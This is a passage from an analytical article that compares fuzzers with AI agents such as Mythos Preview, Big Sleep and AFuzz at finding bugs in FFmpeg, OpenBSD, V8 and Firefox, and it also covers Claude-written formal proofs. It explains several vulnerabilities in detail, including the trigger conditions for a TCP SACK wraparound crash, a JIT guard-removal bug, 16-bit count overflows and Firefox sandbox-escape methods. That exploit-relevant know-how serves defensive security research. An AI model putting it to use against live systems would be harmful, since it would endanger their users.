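Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In Magma's terms, the tools had reached the bug but never triggered it. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so nearly all of those runs probably involved small slice numbers, and repeating them does not bring a fuzzer any closer to 65,535.

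Decoding a short video could also be enough to run the line five million times. A frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels contains 120 × 68 = 8,160 macroblocks. If the line runs once per macroblock, five million runs correspond to about 613 frames, or 25 seconds of video at 25 frames per second. This comparison is rough because Anthropic does not identify the line or explain how it obtained the count.

The input that triggers the bug is extreme. In a valid video every slice contains at least one macroblock, so the frame must have at least

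65,536 = 256 × 256 macroblocks,

which is 4,096 × 4,096 pixels if the frame is square. Each macroblock would then have to be a slice of its own. An ordinary 4K frame, at 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, has only 32,400 macroblocks. A malformed file might get by with a smaller frame, but it would still need all the slices. In the usual byte-stream format each slice begins with a three-byte start code and a one-byte header, so 65,536 of them take up at least 262,144 bytes before any picture data. Fuzzers generally favour much shorter inputs.

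Coverage feedback would not guide AFL towards such a file, because slices beyond the 128th do not register as a new loop count. The extra columns in the SQLite flaw of July 2025 likewise produced no new loop count.

libFuzzer's optional mode for comparisons might help a little, since it rewards inputs whose compared values differ in fewer bits. Slice number 127 differs from 65,535 in nine bits. The first slice number to differ in only eight is 255, then 511 differs in seven, and so on. A fuzzer would have to double the number of slices nine times, while keeping the rest of the file readable. It also can't simply copy 65,535 into the input, as it could with a stored tag, because the file does not contain the slice number. FFmpeg obtains the number by counting.

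A symbolic executor would have trouble with the counting as well. Starting from a video file, it would have to go through the slice-reading loop 65,536 times before the slice number reached the required 65,535. Even one undecided branch in the loop would make 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ paths. A solver could satisfy the condition at once if someone ran the comparison by itself with the slice number as an unknown, but that wouldn't show whether any video can make the counter that high.

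A generator that writes valid H.264 video and lets the tester choose the number of slices would have a much better chance of finding the bug. Testers often try values around the limits of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and a short list of these would include 65,536. AddressSanitizer should then detect the bad write. Such a generator needs no language model, but its author would have to think of testing extreme slice counts and allow frames large enough to hold that many slices.

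Anthropic did not report trying to rediscover this bug with a fuzzer, as Google's team did with the SQLite bug. The argument that a general-purpose fuzzer would miss it is therefore based mainly on how the bug works, although years of testing that failed to find it also support the argument.

FFmpeg had received that testing. Zalewski noted in 2016 that AFL came with a sample file from December 2014 that had crashed FFmpeg's H.264 code. Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind had also found an earlier bug involving the same slice table, an out-of-bounds read. To prevent it, Niedermayer (2014), in *h264*, changed when FFmpeg clears the table.

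Fuzzers were still finding new bugs in FFmpeg after the April report. FFmpeg's *Commit graph* includes a fix from May 2026 that credits OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's search had not found every bug either. In August 2026 the security company AISLE used its own AI system to find seven more vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, including a 19-year-old buffer overflow.

### OpenBSD: a number both before and after

The oldest bug in the April report was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in the handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. With an option called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, the receiver can also acknowledge a range of bytes that arrived after a gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, called holes, to track which bytes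 to resend.

When a new SACK range arrives, OpenBSD removes any holes it covers. If the range reveals a new gap beyond the previous data, OpenBSD adds a hole to the end of the list. The bug appears when one range does both and the list has only one hole. OpenBSD deletes that hole, then tries to attach the new one to it, and the kernel crashes.

This looks impossible. The range must start at or before the hole's start to remove the hole, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one. That byte lies beyond the hole, so no ordinary number meets both conditions.

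TCP sequence numbers, however, are 32 bits long and wrap around to 0. OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by subtracting them and checking whether the signed result is negative. This works as long as the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was within the expected limits but did not check the start, so the start could be much further away.

A smaller version with 8-bit numbers shows the effect. Signed results then run from −128 to 127, and anything larger wraps around by 256. Suppose that the hole starts at 10, the highest acknowledged byte is 20, and the new range claims to start at 147:

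- 147 − 10 = 137, which wraps to 137 − 256 = −119. The result is negative, so 147 counts as coming before 10.
- 20 − 147 = −127. The result is negative, so 20 counts as coming before 147.

The start is now both before 10 and after 20, and the impossible condition is true.

OpenBSD (2026) published a fix on March 25. The system now ignores ranges that start too early and checks that the list still has a last hole before attaching a new one. According to Plura's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the fix took three lines, and OpenBSD classified it as a reliability fix. The bug let a remote attacker crash a machine, but Anthropic did not report a way to take control of one.

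### What fuzzing OpenBSD's TCP code had received

OpenBSD developers had been fuzzing the kernel since 2018. Lindqvist's *Fuzzing the OpenBSD Kernel* describes using syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer that generates sequences of system calls. At that stage it supported 225 calls and had found several bugs. OpenBSD recorded coverage separately for each thread, and only during that thread's own system calls. So if another thread processed an incoming packet, the fuzzer would have received no feedback about the code that handled it.

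The fuzzer went beyond system calls, at least later on. Its code for BSD systems can send packets into the kernel through a virtual network interface, and syzkaller's list of OpenBSD bugs includes several in networking, such as one in how the kernel handles overlapping packet fragments. In August 2022, syzbot, the service that runs syzkaller continuously, reported a crash with a garbled message that appears to name `tcp_output`, the function that sends TCP data (syzbot, 2022, *panic*). Fuzzing had therefore probably reached part of OpenBSD's TCP code, but none of these records shows that it reached the function that handles SACK.

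Plura points out that a fuzzer would have needed a start number about 2³¹ away from the real hole. Finding one may not be the hard part, because flipping the highest bit of a 32-bit number moves it by exactly 2³¹, and bit flips are among AFL's most basic mutations. In the 8-bit example, flipping the highest bit of 19 gives 147.

Setting up the connection is probably harder. The fuzzer needs an open connection on which OpenBSD has sent data, with exactly one hole in the list, and its next packet must fit the connection's current sequence numbers. A harness that set up this state and let the fuzzer vary the SACK ranges might have found the bug quickly. A symbolic executor could also do well with this harness, since solvers handle wraparound in 32-bit arithmetic exactly. So the bug's 27-year survival is better evidence of how people had tested OpenBSD's TCP code than of what fuzzers or solvers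 can find.

### What the searches cost

For both projects, Anthropic gave each agent the program and its source code and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Each agent then started from a different file, beginning with the most promising ones, and could run the program and use a debugger. Finally, another agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

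| | FFmpeg | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Several hundred | About 1,000 |
| Cost of the whole search | About $10,000 | Under $20,000 |
| Results | The H.264 bug and several other important vulnerabilities | The SACK bug and several dozen other findings |
| Cost of the run that found the featured bug | Not given | Under $50 |

Carlini and colleagues stress that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone looking for the SACK bug would have had to budget for the whole search. However, the $20,000 also produced other findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average was under $500 per finding, though many of these were presumably less serious. None of these figures appears to include the cost of checking the reports or fixing the bugs.

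At an assumed price of 4 cents per core-hour, the same $20,000 would pay for 500,000 core-hours of fuzzing, or about 57 years on a single core. More computing would not help a fuzzer whose harness never sets up a SACK hole, but part of the money could pay a programmer to write a better harness. Anthropic did not test what either approach would have found for the same price.

### Mythos Preview on OSS-Fuzz targets

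Anthropic also tests its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Each model runs once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program executes next).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (each) | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | One, at tier 3 | None |
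| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview thus produced a tier 1 or tier 2 crash at about 8.5 percent of the entry points. If the older models' figures for the two tiers don't overlap, it found a little over twice as many of these crashes as they did. The difference was greater at the top of the scale, as it was when Anthropic had the models write exploits for known Firefox bugs.

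The test compared models with one another and had no fuzzer as a control. Some of the 595 crashes could be known bugs that nobody had fixed, or could occur only when a function receives arguments no real program would pass. The total therefore isn't a reliable count of bugs that fuzzers had missed, even though OSS-Fuzz tests these projects continuously. Anthropic describes the targets as fully patched only when discussing the ten tier 5 cases, and it doesn't say how many of the 7,000 entry points had a fuzzing harness that worked well.

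### Smaller models shown the same code

Soon after the April report, Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argued that finding such bugs did not require a restricted frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave smaller and cheaper models the relevant code for two of Anthropic's examples, the SACK bug and a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the network file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD.

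All eight models that Fort tested spotted the FreeBSD overflow, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The SACK bug was harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the whole chain of causes and Kimi K2 identified part of it, but Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

After a reader reported that one of the models still saw a bug in the corrected FreeBSD code, Fort ran most of the models three times each on the code before and after the fix:

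| Model | Found the FreeBSD bug | Recognised the fixed code as safe | Fort's grade on the SACK bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The last three models labeled the code vulnerable every time, whether or not it was. They identified the right overflow in the original code, but their verdicts alone would be useless for searching thousands of functions, nearly all of them safe. A system built on these models would need another way to reject false reports, such as running the program with AddressSanitizer.

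Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because they received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints such as a suggestion to consider wraparound. Fort argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the code in a similar way before asking a model about it.

Later attempts came closer to a real search. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models repeatedly found the FreeBSD bug without being told where to look. When *System Over Model, Tested* repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both at first appeared to have missed the bug. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who replicated such findings with commercial models and a custom workflow, and credits the workflow for much of the capability.

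*FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision* also describes a replication of the FFmpeg finding, using a system that combines logical rules about compiled code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model than Mythos Preview. The first attempt failed to connect the steps, but after the developer refined the rules, the system flagged the collision for under $12. The developer already knew about the bug and did not confirm the result by running FFmpeg. Like the $50 for the successful OpenBSD run, the $12 therefore doesn't measure the cost of discovering an unknown bug.

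If a cheap model in a good system can find the same bugs, Mythos Preview adds less to what other language models can do. Stenberg made a similar argument about curl, saying that somebody else would have found its 45 flaws without Anthropic's scans. But Fort did not run a fuzzer on either bug, and a small model's success is not evidence that a fuzzer would have succeeded. Testing whether a fuzzer could find the bugs would require running fuzzers on the unfixed versions of FFmpeg and OpenBSD, with harnesses written by people who did not know about the bugs.

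## Fuzzers and language models run side by side on Chrome and Firefox

Since April 2026, Google has run a fuzzer and a language-model agent side by side on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The fuzzer is Fuzzilli, and the agent is Big Sleep, which found the SQLite bug of 2024. Fuzzilli was well prepared and searched the same new code as Big Sleep, so we don't have to guess what such a fuzzer would have found, as we did with FFmpeg and OpenBSD. Groß, one of Fuzzilli's developers, published the comparison in October 2026. Mozilla has also described its use of Claude on Firefox, with larger numbers but a looser comparison with fuzzing.

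### V8 and its compilers

V8 runs programs that websites supply in JavaScript or WebAssembly, a compact low-level format. An attacker who knows of a memory-safety bug in V8 may therefore only need to get someone to open a web page.

The engine first translates a program into simple instructions, which an interpreter carries out one at a time. This is slow, so V8 tracks which functions run often and compiles them into machine code while the program is running, a technique called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. V8 has several JIT compilers, including Maglev and the more thorough TurboFan, and a function that keeps running often can pass from one to the next.

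JavaScript programmers don't declare what type of value a variable holds. In `a + b`, the two values could be whole numbers, fractions or pieces of text. If the first few hundred calls all use whole numbers, the compiler produces fast code for whole numbers and puts a check, called a guard, in front of it. When a guard fails, the engine goes back to the interpreter. Compilers also remove guards that look redundant, and removing one that was needed can be dangerous.

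Groß and colleagues describe such a mistake in WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari. The compiled code handled a function that creates an object and writes a number into an array:

1. A guard checked that the array held only fractional numbers, which the engine stores as raw 64-bit values.
2. The code then created the new object. The compiler treated this step as harmless, so it didn't check the array again afterwards.
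3. However, a web page could arrange for its own code to run during that step and put an object into the array. The engine then switched the array to a different storage format, in which some entries are pointers.
4. The compiled code still wrote a raw number into the array. When the program later read that entry, the engine used the attacker's number as a memory address.

To trigger this bug, a program must call the function many times in the same way, so that the engine compiles it, and then call it once in a different way. Random edits to JavaScript text rarely produce such a program. Most break the syntax, and many of the rest cause an error that ends the program before the compiler starts. Older fuzzers wrapped each statement in a `try`/`catch` block to survive errors, but these blocks change how the compiler optimises the code. When Groß and colleagues added them to programs that had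 triggered bugs, most of the programs no longer did.

### How Fuzzilli mutates programs

Fuzzilli therefore works on programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, and translates them into JavaScript only to run them. A FuzzIL program is a list of simple instructions, each of which takes its inputs from numbered variables. Here is an invented example:

```
v0 <- LoadInt '7'
v1 <- LoadFloat '0.5'
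v2 <- BinaryOperation v0 '*' v1
v3 <- CreateArray [v0, v2]
```

In JavaScript this is `[7, 7 * 0.5]`. The documentation of Fuzzilli describes four basic kinds of mutation, which could change the example as follows:

| Mutation | Change to the example | Result in JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an input | The multiplication uses `v0` twice | `[7, 7 * 7]` |
| Change an operation | `*` becomes `/` | `[7, 7 / 0.5]` |
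| Splice in part of another program | Lines that compute a square root arrive and take `v1` as their input | The array, plus `Math.sqrt(0.5)` |
| Generate new code | A new line compares `v0` with `v2` | The array, plus `7 < 7 * 0.5` |

Every result is valid JavaScript, and even a small edit can affect how a compiler handles the code. For instance, replacing the input turns an array containing a fraction into one with only whole numbers.

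A program with valid syntax can still cause errors when it runs, such as by calling a number as if it were a function. Fuzzilli roughly tracks each variable's likely type to avoid such errors. It also undoes any mutation that causes an error and never adds a failing program to its corpus. In tests by Groß and colleagues, between 50 and 75 percent of the generated programs ran without an uncaught error.

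The rest of the procedure resembles AFL's loop, except that Fuzzilli applies several mutations to a program in succession and runs the program after each one. The corpus can start from a single line. The developers also lowered the engines' thresholds so that a function would be compiled after about 100 calls.

Over six months, this method found 17 vulnerabilities in the engines of Chrome, Safari and Firefox, four of them in V8. Each session ran for about a week on around 500 processor cores, or roughly 84,000 core-hours, compared with 150 core-hours for Google's AFL run on SQLite in 2024. Fuzzilli has improved since then, and some of its newer mutations inspect values while the program runs and choose an operation that suits them. Fuzzilli is therefore a much stronger baseline than AFL was for SQLite.

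### Big Sleep's daily review

Big Sleep runs once a day, when Google prompts it to review the new commits to V8 and write a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, and the first of them usually pick up a change within a few hours. Both systems report through ClusterFuzz, Google's service for managing fuzzers and sorting crashes, which files the reports in Chrome's bug tracker.

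Big Sleep also checks Chrome code outside V8. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), it and another tool, CodeMender, check all changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, at least one of them critical.

Fuzzers have usually removed the easy bugs from old code before anyone runs a model on it, which skews the comparison. On new V8 code, Fuzzilli starts first, but the model starts within about a day.

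### Three ways to count the reports

Groß took the counts from Chrome's bug tracker for April to September 2026, and the ranking changed with each filter:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports typed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many configuration and integration problems. One was that V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. These were real bugs with little effect on security, so Groß kept only the reports that the tracker lists as vulnerabilities. This filter removed 78 percent of Big Sleep's reports and 44 percent of Fuzzilli's.

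Fuzzilli leads by a wide margin in the second row, but its count includes many duplicates. Groß gives the example of a May 11 report that ClusterFuzz filed, assigned to an engineer, and closed later the same day because the test case no longer made V8 fail. No developer had touched the report. It most likely described a bug that someone had just fixed under another report. ClusterFuzz compares crashes by their stack traces, the lists of functions active at the moment of the crash. The two traces differed slightly, so ClusterFuzz had treated them as two bugs.

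Selecting only the reports marked as fixed would not reliably remove such cases. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability report as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one code fix referred to it. About one in five of Fuzzilli's reports passed this test, compared with nearly half of Big Sleep's. A fuzzer can reach the same fault through many programs that crash in different places, which probably explains much of the gap.

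The remaining difference of 45 to 37 is small enough to be luck. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, we would expect 41 from each, with a standard deviation of

√82 / 2 ≈ 4.5.

Big Sleep's 45 is less than one standard deviation above 41. Groß likewise calls the result roughly a tie.

When both systems report the same bug and a developer marks the later report as a duplicate, the last filter counts only the earlier one. The totals therefore measure speed as well as ability.

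### Why the overlap is 25 percent or 60 percent

Groß found a 25 percent overlap between the bugs the two systems reported in those six months. Their totals were 37 and 45, so they shared between 9 and 20 vulnerabilities, depending on whether the 25 percent is a share of Fuzzilli's total or of the combined 82.

Groß warns that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix bugs quickly. If they fix a bug the same day Fuzzilli reports it, Big Sleep may never analyze the faulty code. The tracker then shows that only Fuzzilli found the bug, although Big Sleep might have found it the next day. Failing to match duplicate reports can also hide overlap, because one shared bug then looks like two.

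The overlap is reduced further because an agent doesn't find the same bugs every time. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) measured this on V8 with their own agent, AFuzz, which starts from a known bug and looks for related ones. For each of 21 bugs that versions of the agent had already found, they ran it five more times from the same starting point. The best version found the bug again in 32 of 105 attempts, or about 30 percent, and found 15 of the 21 bugs at least once.

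Suppose that an agent has a 30 percent chance of finding each bug, independently in each run. If we run it twice, the share of bugs found both times is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, and the share found at least once is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent. The overlap between the two runs is then

9 / 51 ≈ 18 percent,

even though they come from the same agent. An overlap of 25 percent between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep is therefore weak evidence that the two differ in what they are able to find.

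Language models also report mostly different flaws from one another. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same code with the same search framework. After Echo removed repeats and false reports, 121 potential issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by just one.

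Google's researchers therefore ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to test what each system could find in principle. They found an overlap of roughly 60 percent. Like Boeck's Heartbleed test, such experiments can instead overstate what a system can find. Fuzzilli's developers can add code generators for patterns that have often caused bugs, so today's Fuzzilli may find some old bugs partly because its developers learned from them. A language model's training data may have included descriptions of published bugs.

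The two figures give quite different impressions of what an agent adds. Suppose that the systems find 100 vulnerabilities between them, and that those found by only one system are split evenly:

| Overlap, as a share of all 100 | Fuzzer finds | Agent adds | Gain over the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 62 or 63 | 37 or 38 | About 60 percent |
| 60 percent | 80 | 20 | 25 percent |

Even at 60 percent, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems. Groß recommends that software makers use both.

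V8 is also a favourable target for fuzzing. Few programs have a purpose-built fuzzer that has been developed for years and run with so much computing power. An agent might add more when fuzzing ordinary software, but Groß left other targets to future work.

### What a bug costs

Groß did not compare costs. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz efficient, but not Big Sleep, and has tuned neither to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

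Park and Yun give costs for their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. With a budget of about $1,000, the simplest version found eight bugs in V8, at $124 each. A more elaborate version found three, at $329 each. When they removed the known bugs that served as starting points, the agent found one bug for about $1,000 at the same effort setting. These counts are too small to rank the designs, and many of the bugs that AFuzz finds have little effect on security. The experiments only compare versions of the agent, so they don't show what Fuzzilli would have found for the same money.

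### A compiler bug that needs 66,000 branches

One of AFuzz's finds shows how a model can use a known bug to find another that a fuzzer would not reach by mutation. Big Sleep had earlier found a bug in Maglev, which stores an operation's input count in 16 bits. A JavaScript function with enough local variables pushed the count past the 16-bit maximum of 65,535.

AFuzz studied that bug and looked for other places that made the same mistake. It found one in Turboshaft, a different part of V8's compiler, where the trigger involves WebAssembly. WebAssembly has an instruction that chooses among many destinations, like a long list of numbered exits. V8 allows up to 65,520 entries in one list, which is just under the limit. AFuzz put two lists of 33,000 entries in opposite branches of an `if` statement and pointed all of them at the same place. The compiler then had to record 66,000 inputs there,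 but it kept only the lowest 16 bits:

66,000 − 65,536 = 464.

Later stages relied on the 464 and could access memory out of bounds. As with the SQLite bug, release builds leave out the assertion that would catch this.

The two bugs have the same underlying mistake, but their triggers have almost nothing in common. A fuzzer that started from the program for the Maglev bug would mutate a JavaScript function with thousands of variables, and no short series of edits turns that function into a WebAssembly module with two huge lists. Someone could write a generator for oversized WebAssembly lists, as with the video generator for FFmpeg, but they would first have to suspect that the length of the lists mattered.

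AFuzz found 40 bugs in about a month of running, including three duplicates. Google paid a total of $35,000 in bounties for four of the bugs. Several others make V8 produce wrong results, such as incorrect rounding on two uncommon types of processor, without compromising memory safety.

Google says that fuzzing remains especially effective at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. This fits the way Fuzzilli works. It splices programs together, so it tries combinations that nobody had a reason to try, whereas an agent reviewing a commit tends to look at code visibly connected to that commit. But Google gives no examples or counts to support the claim, and one of Mozilla's bugs is evidence against it.

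### Claude on Firefox

Mozilla's work with Claude began in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in all of 2025.

Claude also found 90 other bugs. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, some of the less serious findings were failed assertions, which overlapped with what fuzzing traditionally finds. Mozilla says Claude also found distinct classes of logic errors that Mozilla's fuzzers had not, but gives no count for either group.

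Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on high-risk code, but they only read the code and produced too many false reports. The new system runs many agents in parallel. Each agent searches one file and tests suspected bugs by writing and running test cases. Engineers could replace the model without changing the rest of the system, and they soon moved from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview.

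Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In 2025 it had usually fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month from all sources. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains where they came from:

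| Source | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Models thus found about 345 of the bugs, more than nine times as many as fuzzing and Mozilla's other techniques. On V8, Big Sleep found only 1.2 times as many vulnerabilities as Fuzzilli.

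Much of this difference probably comes from the age of the code. Mozilla was searching the whole browser with capable models for the first time, and some of the bugs had been there for 15 or 20 years. Fuzzers had had all that time to find the bugs they could. A backlog like this can be cleared only once. Big Sleep and Fuzzilli were both searching new code, which had no such backlog. Mozilla intends to scan changes to Firefox as developers make them, and those results would be easier to compare with V8's.

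Fuzzing also kept finding bugs. Together with Mozilla's other techniques, it accounted for about 37 fixes in April, more than Mozilla used to make in a month from all sources combined.

### What Mozilla's fuzzers had missed

Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports. It chose them somewhat arbitrarily from different parts of the browser, so they illustrate the kinds of bug the models found but not how common each kind is.

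One bug involves an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows. A table cell can span several rows, and Firefox limits the span a page can set because it stores the number in 16 bits. But a span of 0 means that the cell extends to the end of its section of the table. Firefox then calculates the span from the number of rows, so the limit doesn't apply and the stored number overflows. Mozilla notes that fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

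FFmpeg's slice bug and AFuzz's compiler bug also required a count above 65,535, and coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer toward such a count. The Firefox bug is easier to trigger in that it doesn't need a large file, as the FFmpeg bug does. Mozilla describes its test case as extremely small, presumably because a short script can add the rows in a loop.

Another bug was in the JIT compiler, the part of a browser that Fuzzilli was built to test. An incorrect comparison let the compiler remove the code that initialises a WebAssembly object, which could give an attacker control over memory. Mozilla says its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively.

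A 15-year-old bug in the `<legend>` element, which captions part of a form, is harder to reconcile with Google's view of what fuzzers do best. Triggering it takes a precise combination of edge cases in distant parts of the browser, including the limit on how deeply function calls can nest and the clean-up of unused memory. Google describes finding such long-range interactions as a strength of fuzzing. This is only one bug, but it shows that models can find them too.

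Several other reports describe sandbox escapes. Firefox runs a website's code in a process with few permissions, and a more privileged parent process handles tasks such as opening files. The two processes exchange messages. An attacker who has taken over the restricted process can send messages that an uncompromised Firefox never would, and a bug in how the parent handles them may let the attacker out of the sandbox.

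Mozilla calls these bugs notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing. A fuzzer that only generates web pages can trigger only the messages that normal Firefox code sends. To imitate the attacker, Mozilla lets the model change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only in the restricted process. The model can then write a new harness for each bug it suspects. In one case it sent a chosen "not a number" value, which the parent process treated as a pointer to an object.

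Two of the sandbox escapes occur only if two processes act in a particular order. For one of the Firefox bugs, the model sent thousands of certificate fingerprints to slow a copying loop, which gave the other process more time to interfere. In a talk on Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith also said that concurrency bugs remain hard to find by fuzzing.

To trigger some bugs, the model had to simulate a server or a user. In one case it acted as a malicious DNS server by intercepting the calls Firefox makes to look up a website's network address. In another it altered the colour picker so that a test could choose a colour without a human click. A fuzzer given the same setup might well find these bugs too.

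An ordinary fuzzer could not have found one of the reported Firefox flaws, because it causes no failure when the program runs. Firefox let the restricted process send any wallpaper image to the parent process, which decoded it. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a bug. The model did not need to find such a bug, only to identify that the parent was handling untrusted data. Google describes a similar find in Chrome, a 13-year-old bug that let a compromised process get the browser to read local files.

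Such cases may be a minority among the serious bugs. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity for symptoms such as an out-of-bounds access reported by AddressSanitizer, which its fuzzers can also use. So for most of the 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox 150, the fuzzers probably had a suitable oracle but never produced an input that triggered the fault. Mozilla did not report rerunning its fuzzers with better harnesses or more time to see whether they could find the 271 bugs, so Firefox has no figure to compare with Google's 60 percent.

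Mozilla compared the model with people and said it had seen no bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher," according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Before 2026, bugs that Firefox's fuzzers couldn't reach went unfound until one of these researchers read the right piece of code. Against a baseline of both fuzzers and experts, the model's main contribution would therefore be finding such bugs sooner, though the time saved could be considerable for bugs that had already gone unfound for 15 or 20 years.

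## Machine-checked proofs for libraries that OSS-Fuzz already tests

A mathematical proof must cover every possible input, so within stated limits it can settle how many bugs are left, which can't be determined from the number that Fuzzilli or Claude has found. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, applied them to software that OSS-Fuzz had already been testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

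Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. It used to take experts years of work, so few projects could do it.

### From a harness to a theorem

A fuzzing harness already contains most of what a proof needs, because the tester expects the program to finish without crashing whatever the input. The researchers turned that expectation into a statement about the compiled program:

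for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. The proofs cover 239 harnesses, about two per library. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of computing could test them all.

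Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs. Rocq's core, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs.

A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, which is more than anyone could read. The proof for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The work took a few weeks.

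### How a proof covers inputs that nobody has run

This invented program copies its input into a buffer and leaves out the spaces:

```c
char buf[64];
size_t n = 0;
char b;

while (n != 64 && next_byte(&b)) {
    if (b != ' ') {
        buf[n] = b;
        n++;
    }
}
```

A fuzzer could run this program for years without a crash, but that would not prove it never crashes. A symbolic executor would run into path explosion, because each byte may or may not be a space.

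A proof can avoid both problems with a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the loop begins another round. Here the invariant is *n* ≤ 64:

1. At the start *n* is 0, so the condition holds.
2. If the condition holds and the loop continues, *n* isn't 64, so it is at most 63. The write therefore lands inside the buffer, which has positions 0 to 63.
3. After the write, *n* goes up by 1 and is at most 64. If the byte was a space, *n* stays the same. Either way, the condition holds for the next round.

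The argument is the same for an input of five bytes and one of 50 million.

Now suppose that a programmer changes the code to store each line break as two characters, a backslash and the letter n, and to add 2 to *n*. Step 2 then requires *n* + 1 to be at most 63, but we know only that *n* is at most 63. The proof fails only for *n* = 63, which points to an input that triggers the bug: 63 letters followed by a line break. The line break's second character lands at position 64, outside the buffer. *n* then goes from 63 to 65, skipping 64, the value at which the loop would have stopped, so the loop keeps writing.

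A proof can fail even when the program has no bug. Without the invariant, step 2 would fail for the correct program too, because nothing would rule out *n* = 70. Someone then has to find a suitable invariant or an input that really crashes the program. Claude had to do this for compiled code, where the conditions concern processor registers and memory addresses instead of named variables.

### What the proofs leave out

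In Magma's terms, a proof solves the problem of triggering a bug, because it covers every input within the limits. It still can't reach bugs in code that the harness leaves out, or detect bugs that don't violate the stated property. For example, a proof about OSS-Fuzz's SQLite harness would have missed the bug in `generate_series`, which that harness leaves out.

The property also allows a library to return wrong answers, as long as it exits normally. In one case, according to OpenNET, Anthropic went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

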